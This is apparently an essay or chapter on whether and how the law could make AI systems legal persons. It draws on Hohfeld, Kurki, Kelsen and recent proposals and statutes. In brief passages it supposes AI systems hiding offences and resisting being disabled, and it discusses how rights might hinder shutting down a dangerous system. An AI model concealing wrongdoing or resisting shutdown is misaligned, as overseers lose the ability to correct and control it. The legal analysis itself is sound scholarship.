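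None of this proves that Tommy or the elephants had the claim. When *Breheny* was decided, no court had granted one of the group's petitions. Laws against cruelty place duties on keepers, but we cannot derive such a claim from them, because a duty must be owed to someone and Hohfeld's scheme does not determine whether that is the animal or the state.

### Are companies only people in another form?

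Hohfeld had written about companies before he published the scheme. California law at the time made each stockholder personally liable for part of the corporation's debts, in proportion to the stock held. In articles on this rule, beginning with "Nature of Stockholders' Individual Liability for Corporation Debts" (1909), he argued that a corporation, like a partnership, is a form in which natural persons do business together. In his view, only human beings act, and only they ultimately have rights and duties. Kelsen later traced the duties of companies to human conduct too.

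On this theory, "the club owes the seller £10,000" is shorthand for a long description of what the members, the treasurer and the seller may do, must do and can change. The description has to include a rule about whether the seller can pursue the members' own savings, and such rules have varied. Frey (1952), in *Legal Analysis and the "De Facto" Doctrine*, points out that incorporation does not inevitably free members from personal liability. *Watered Stock Commissions Blue Sky Laws Stock without Par Value* calls the exemption "a modern invention" and dates it to 1830 in Massachusetts and 1855 in England for the stockholders of business and manufacturing companies. Corporations had been making contracts long before that. A company's power to incur debts is therefore separate from its members' immunity from those debts, and legislators can grant the power without the immunity.

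Hohfeld wrote as though only human beings could hold his eight positions. His list of the facts that create a contract includes that each party is a human being, and he explained a power as a person's control, by an act of will, over the facts that change a legal relation. But the logic of correlatives and opposites does not depend on the parties being human. "y owes x a duty" has the same structure whether x is a banker, a baby or an elephant.

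The abilities a holder needs depend on the position. To have a claim or an immunity, x need not do anything, because the relation concerns what y must do or cannot do. A duty is of little use unless it can affect the conduct of whoever owes it. Kramer states Hohfeld's notion of a power as an ability to change legal relations by some course of conduct, without mentioning human beings. This notion is so broad that even a thief exercises a power by stealing, since the theft gives the police new powers to arrest him. Kurki has proposed a narrower notion, legal competence, which requires the actor to intend the legal result. An AI system that places binding orders clearly has a power in Kramer's sense, but whether it has a competence depends on what we count as intention in a machine.

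Hohfeld's scheme makes sense only once somebody has decided which things can be parties to a legal relation, and the scheme itself does not settle this. A hammer, for example, owes nobody a duty to refrain from anything, so a literal reading of the formulas gives it a privilege to do anything, which is absurd. Hohfeld assumed that the parties were human beings, but legislators can add AI systems without changing the scheme's logic.

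His theory of companies is harder to extend to AI. Suppose legislators register an AI system as the owner of a fund, with no members, human managers or beneficiaries. A creditor sues, and a court officer takes the money. The creditor and the officer are human, but the party that lost the money is not, so the system's dealings can't be any human being's dealings "in another form". We can still describe the case with Hohfeld's eight positions by putting the system at one end of the relation, but his 1909 theory requires a human being there.

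### An unpaid bill for $50,000

An AI purchasing system orders goods for $50,000. The seller delivers them, the system's owner uses them up in its business, and nobody pays. Assume the owner can pay, and leave aside other doctrines that might bind the owner, such as the rule that people must sometimes pay for benefits they have received. How much the seller can recover depends on which legal positions the law has given to whom.

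(a) *The system is a tool whose orders bind its owner.* The owner owes the seller $50,000, and the system has no legal position at all. One can say that the owner exercised a power to make the contract by putting the system to work, although the owner did not choose this particular order. *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, 2021) describes a similar arrangement, in which software without legal personality creates contractual rights and duties for its users.

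(b) *The system has a power to bind its owner, but only up to $40,000.* Hohfeld analysed human agency the same way, as a power in the agent and a liability in the principal. Above $40,000, the system has a disability and the owner an immunity. The $50,000 order exceeds the limit, so it does not bind the owner, and the seller loses the full amount. But "up to $40,000" could also mean that a larger order binds the owner for the first $40,000, which would cut the seller's loss to $10,000, so a drafter would have to choose between the two rules.

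(c) *The system is a registered entity with a fund of $20,000, and its owner is immune from its debts.* The entity owes the whole $50,000. The seller can sue it and have the fund seized, but cannot collect from the owner. If there are no other creditors, the seller collects $20,000 and still has a claim to the remaining $30,000, but the entity has no money left to pay it.

| | Owner | System | Seller | Seller's loss |
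|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Tool | Duty to pay $50,000 | None | Claim to $50,000 against the owner | $0 |
| (b) Limited power | Liability to be bound by orders up to $40,000; immunity from larger ones; no duty to pay for this one | Power to bind the owner up to $40,000; disability above that; no duty to pay | No-right that the owner pay | $50,000 |
| (c) Registered entity | Immunity from the entity's debts; no duty to pay | Duty to pay $50,000; liability to have its $20,000 fund seized | Claim to $50,000 against the entity; power to have the fund seized; no-right that the owner pay | $30,000 |

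A lawyer would call the system a legal person in (c) but not in (a). Its status in (b) is uncertain, because it has a power but no claim or duty, and the orthodox definition does not settle whether a power alone is enough. The seller does best in (a), where the system is not a person, worst in (b), where its status is doubtful, and in between in (c), where it is a person. The seller loses $30,000 in (c) because the owner is immune, so making the system a person has mainly helped its owner. If the order had been for $15,000, the seller could have recovered the full price under all three arrangements.

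## Deciding which rights and duties an AI system should have

On the orthodox view, legislators who give an AI system even one right or duty make it a legal person, even if they don't intend to. Kurki rejects this view because it misclassifies somebody whichever of the two main theories of rights one accepts.

The will theory holds that rights protect the choices of those able to make them, while the interest theory holds that rights protect the interests of any being that has them. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma. If the will theory is right, infants hold no rights, yet lawyers count them as persons. If the interest theory is right, animals hold rights under anti-cruelty laws, yet judges deny that animals are persons.

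A defender of the orthodox view could reply that nobody owes the duties in animal welfare laws to the animals themselves. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read these laws as creating responsibilities between persons. The defender could instead accept that animals are persons to a small extent, though judges do not use the word that way.

Kurki relies on how lawyers ordinarily classify things, but those classifications have not always been stable. For example, Kurki counts American slaves as nonpersons, but in *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a federal statute against stealing mail.

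### Personhood as a cluster

Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a cluster of incidents, none of them necessary or sufficient. The passive incidents, which mostly protect their holder, include legal standing, safeguards for life and liberty, owning property, not being property, and counting as a victim of crimes and civil wrongs. The active incidents are legal competences, such as making contracts, and liability for one's own conduct, which Kurki calls onerous legal personhood. An adult of sound mind has nearly all of these, and an infant has mainly the passive ones. Animals have a few (in Utah, for example, a pet can be the beneficiary of a trust), but too few to be persons. Kurki gives no minimum number and accepts that many cases fall between persons and nonpersons.

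For Kelsen, by contrast, any connected set of norms makes up a person, so there is no threshold to reach. Kurki (2019) also limits what legislators can do, arguing in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* that normally only something of "ultimate value", which matters for its own sake, can hold a claim. So on this view an idol or a river is not a legal person, even if a statute calls it one.

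This limit is the most doubtful part of the theory. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and a lawyer can work out who may sue whom under that law without first deciding whether rivers have ultimate value.

### Protecting, punishing and trading with AI systems

In the chapter, Kurki distinguishes three purposes people might have in making AI systems legal persons, each of which calls for different incidents. Kurki does not argue for or against making them persons.

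If people came to believe that household robots feel pain, legislators might protect the robots for their own sake by passing what Kurki calls a Robot Welfare Act, which would forbid gratuitous cruelty. Under the interest theory, the robots would then hold rights if they do have ultimate value. Kurki still would not call them persons, though they would probably qualify if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. Legislators who are worried only about robots' pain can therefore forbid the cruelty without changing the law on ownership or shutdown.

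The law can hold a system accountable for its conduct even if the system lacks ultimate value, as long as it adjusts its behaviour to the penalty. Kurki gives three reasons not to rely on programming every system to obey the law: some programmers will refuse, systems will sometimes be mistaken about the law, and some breaches do good. For example, a small hotel might break its contract with a family of four by moving them across the road, at a 30 per cent discount, because a party of twelve wants the whole building, and everyone would be better off.

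Fines work only if the system owns something. Suppose a trading system could make $10,000 from inside information, with a one-in-five chance that investigators catch it. If it maximises expected profit, only a penalty above $50,000 will deter it, and a system with a fund of $20,000 cannot pay that much. Kurki also suggests disabling systems that disobey. This could deter a system that can work out that it would no longer reach its goals, even if it cannot feel fear. But the same reasoning also gives the system a motive to hide its offences and resist being disabled.

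For business purposes, lawyers usually discuss whether to treat an AI system as a tool, a representative or a person. Kurki replaces these options with two scales:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness of assets and debts | The system uses the owner's assets | Partly separate, and the owner can end the arrangement | Completely separate, and nobody can end it |
| Independence in making contracts | Every contract counts as the owner's | Someone can, for example, cancel contracts afterwards | Nobody supervises |

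A bank's trading software is low on both scales. A teenager can be higher on one scale than the other, because her savings are separate from her father's assets but he has some control over how she spends them.

Suppose the bank puts an AI system in charge of a subsidiary company. Kurki compares this to the *peculium*, a fund with which a Roman master could let a slave trade. The master was liable only up to the value of the fund and could take the fund back at will. Because the bank can likewise end the arrangement, Kurki regards the subsidiary as an extension of the bank. The purchasing system registered with its own $20,000 fund would also be an extension of its owner if the owner could dissolve it. Kurki accepts that, for the same reason, a company with a single member is not a distinct legal person. But lawyers classify such companies as persons, and Kurki's case against the orthodox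 view relied on how lawyers classify infants and animals.

An AI system might also end up without an owner. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under American law a founder could form a limited liability company, leave all the company's decisions to an AI system by agreement, and then withdraw. A model statute allows such a company to exist without members for only ninety days, but Bayern thinks founders can waive the limit. Kurki does not vouch for the legal argument but agrees that, if it works, the system would be a legal person. If a customer owed the company $5,000, the system could hold the claim as administrator of the founder's project, even if the system had no ultimate value.

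### Bundles made to order

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also discuss ownerless systems. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue. They argue that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors die or hide behind shell companies.

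Leibo and colleagues propose to treat personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", some owed by the entity and some owed to it. "Addressable" means that others can identify the agent, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. Legislators could then choose a different bundle for each kind of agent, such as "sanctionability without suffrage". The proposal is modelled on Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities can divide ownership into separate rights, such as a right to use land without a right to sell it. Leibo and colleagues place their view close to Kurki's, but they want more freedom to vary what the bundle contains, and they don't make any part of it depend on consciousness.

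Identifying an AI agent is difficult because it can copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as directors can abandon an indebted company and start again under another name. One proposed remedy is compulsory registration. The companies that supply the underlying models would refuse to serve unregistered agents, and a court could revoke an agent's registration or seize money it had deposited. Registration could also provide a document that settles which outputs belong together, which Kelsen's analysis lacked for AI systems.

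Their main precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to compensate victims when the owner is out of reach. Alexander and colleagues deny that such proceedings make anything a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, the court had authority over property in which absent people might have an interest, but the casks were not responsible for anything. This reading is better, and it weakens the argument for personhood, because legislators could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money and stop its software without imposing any duty on the agent. Personhood would be more useful if the agent kept trading, since its customers would need someone to contract with and sue.

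Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems persons, but that none has to and for now all should refrain. He finds neither instrumental reasons, such as making liability easier to place, nor inherent ones, meaning that the system deserves the status, sufficient yet. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to sue the car, which owns nothing. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, already validates contracts made by software without making the software a person. For accidents, Chesterman would require traceable code, human oversight and financial security. Security could help even with the ownerless agent, because a deposit can remain available after the owner is gone.

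Others think there are already good reasons for some rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems basic private-law rights. According to Leibo and colleagues, the argument is that a system without property has nothing to lose and so cannot be deterred. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) defends rights for AI agents without relying on sentience, partly as a counterweight to the power of the companies that control them. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations", according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). Each of these reasons supports only some incidents. For instance, deterrence is a reason to let a system own money, but not to make shutting it down a homicide.

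### Rights that the law may take back

Alexander and colleagues object that this way of choosing incidents overlooks the difference between two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person, which in their usage means created by law, not imaginary. Legislators may withdraw its rights, and a court may dissolve it or look behind it to the people involved. A human being is a non-fictional person, whom the law recognises and whose fundamental rights a state may not simply cancel. We can ask which rights it suits us to grant a fictional person, but we have to ask what a non-fictional person is owed. Alexander and colleagues therefore see no sense in "upgrading" an AI system from one kind to the other.

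They worry that the law will become incoherent if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them money while the law classifies the robots as objects. They do not base their argument on the welfare of AI systems. They would keep classifying the AI systems of 2025 as objects, but tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for some future systems that closely resemble humans. They expect a hybrid status to fail, as it did under slavery, when the law treated enslaved people as persons in some respects and as property in others.

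Part of this division fits Hohfeld's scheme. If legislators cannot withdraw a right, its holder has an immunity and the legislators have a corresponding disability, so permanence is one more thing they can grant or withhold. We cannot use the scheme to determine whether an AI system is owed that immunity.

The law can workably give someone some incidents and withhold others, as it does with infants, so the example of slavery does not show that every mixture fails. Slavery was an atrocity because it imposed duties and punishments on people who were entitled to full protection, and let others own them. This is a reason not to make an AI system liable without protecting it if it may matter for its own sake. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that with such a system we could either sacrifice human lives for something without interests or gravely wrong something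 that has them. He advises against building such systems.

### What a ban on personhood forbids

In 2022, Idaho's legislators barred artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, objects and "environmental elements" from being granted personhood. The bill's sponsor had to redraft it after introducing it because the original wording covered "animals", which include human beings, and did not exempt companies. Since 2024, Utah has barred governmental entities from granting or recognizing the legal personhood of AI and a longer list of other things.

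Liebman finds that the statutes fit neither theory. On the orthodox view, animals in both states are already persons, because laws against cruelty give them rights, yet the statutes deny them personhood. The bundle theory has no sharp border between persons and nonpersons, whereas the statutes presuppose one. On that theory, the ban could mean any of three things:

- *No incidents at all.* This conflicts with the protection that both states already give animals, and with Utah's pet trusts.
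- *Not every incident together.* This forbids almost nothing, since even some human beings lack some incidents. In Utah, for example, a child under five cannot be liable for negligence.
- *Not enough incidents to make a person.* This leaves judges to guess how many are enough.

The strictest reading is less problematic when applied to AI systems than to animals, because AI systems have no existing rights for it to contradict. But AI and animals appear in the same list, so "personhood" presumably means the same for both. Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah bill, also told the House that legislators could still "enhance the rights" of a lake or stream. He evidently thought, as Kurki does, that something could have rights without being a person. The third reading, though vague, therefore fits his remarks best.

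Utah's definition of legal personhood mentions "legal rights and obligations" but not powers. The ban may therefore not cover a purchasing system that has only a power to bind its owner, unless "rights" is read loosely to include powers, a usage Hohfeld criticized. Neither Utah's statute nor Idaho's clearly stops AI from running a company. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban on AI personhood conflicts with the legal personhood of companies run by AI. Both statutes seem to allow a rule that treats a trading system's records as its owner's knowledge, because the rule gives the system no rights, obligations or powers.

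The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's statute in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide. A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied AI, and even corporations, personhood "or any right personhood entails". That wording comes much closer than Utah's to banning each incident, but the legislature replaced it with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. In September 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. The shield provision is the more useful part because it identifies the result that legislators want to prevent.

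### Thinly funded entities

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can divide their business among many of them. A single entity with $2 million can pay in full for $500,000 of damage. If the owner had split the same money equally among a hundred entities, the one that caused the damage would have only $20,000, and $480,000 of the victim's loss would go uncompensated.

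Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. If each of the hundred caused $500,000 of damage, their combined funds would cover 4 per cent of the total. Pooling the risk doesn't help when the entities all fail together. Capital rules like the one for insurers, who must hold enough to stay solvent with a probability of 99.5 per cent, don't help either. A shared failure with a probability below 0.5 per cent may not affect how much capital a firm has to hold, so the firm gains little by preventing it.

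Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover it. The objection therefore applies mainly to the owner's immunity, which legislators can withhold. But it also shows that legislators cannot assess a bundle of rights and duties one entity at a time.

### The slide to full personhood and the off-switch

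Some critics expect limited rights to grow. Ehrett (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that because law develops by analogy, lawyers could use the rights of business corporations to argue for some form of AI personhood. Corporations have already acquired freedom of speech in some places. Alexander and colleagues' point that a fictional person cannot turn into a non-fictional one does not answer this argument, because it concerns what would make sense rather than what courts and voters will do.

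Legal protection does not always lead to personhood. American states began passing laws against animal cruelty in 1821, yet American courts still refuse to treat animals as persons. But an AI system with its own fund might pay lawyers and lobbyists, which animals cannot do. People also grow attached to AI companions and may campaign for them. The risk that limited rights will lead to full personhood therefore depends on which incidents legislators grant. They could, for example, let a system own money but forbid it to spend any on politics.

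The most serious worry, raised by Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, is that rights for AI could make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. A right to make contracts need not have this effect, since legislators can grant it without granting a right to continued existence. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for a future system that it recognised as a natural person with a right to continued existence, because courts regularly balance one person's rights against the safety of others.

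Their argument depends on the difference between deletion and suspension. An operator who suspends a system stores its weights (the numbers produced by training) and its current state, and can restart it later. Permanent deletion might violate the system's rights, they argue, but the law would permit suspension in almost every case that matters for safety, subject to regular safety reviews. They add that a system with rights may be more willing to cooperate than one that people can delete at will.

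This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A dangerous system could cause harm before a hearing began, so operators would need permission to suspend it first and justify the decision afterwards, much as health officials may isolate someone with a contagious disease. A restart would also have to be a possible outcome of the reviews, because a suspension that nobody ever lifts differs little from deletion.
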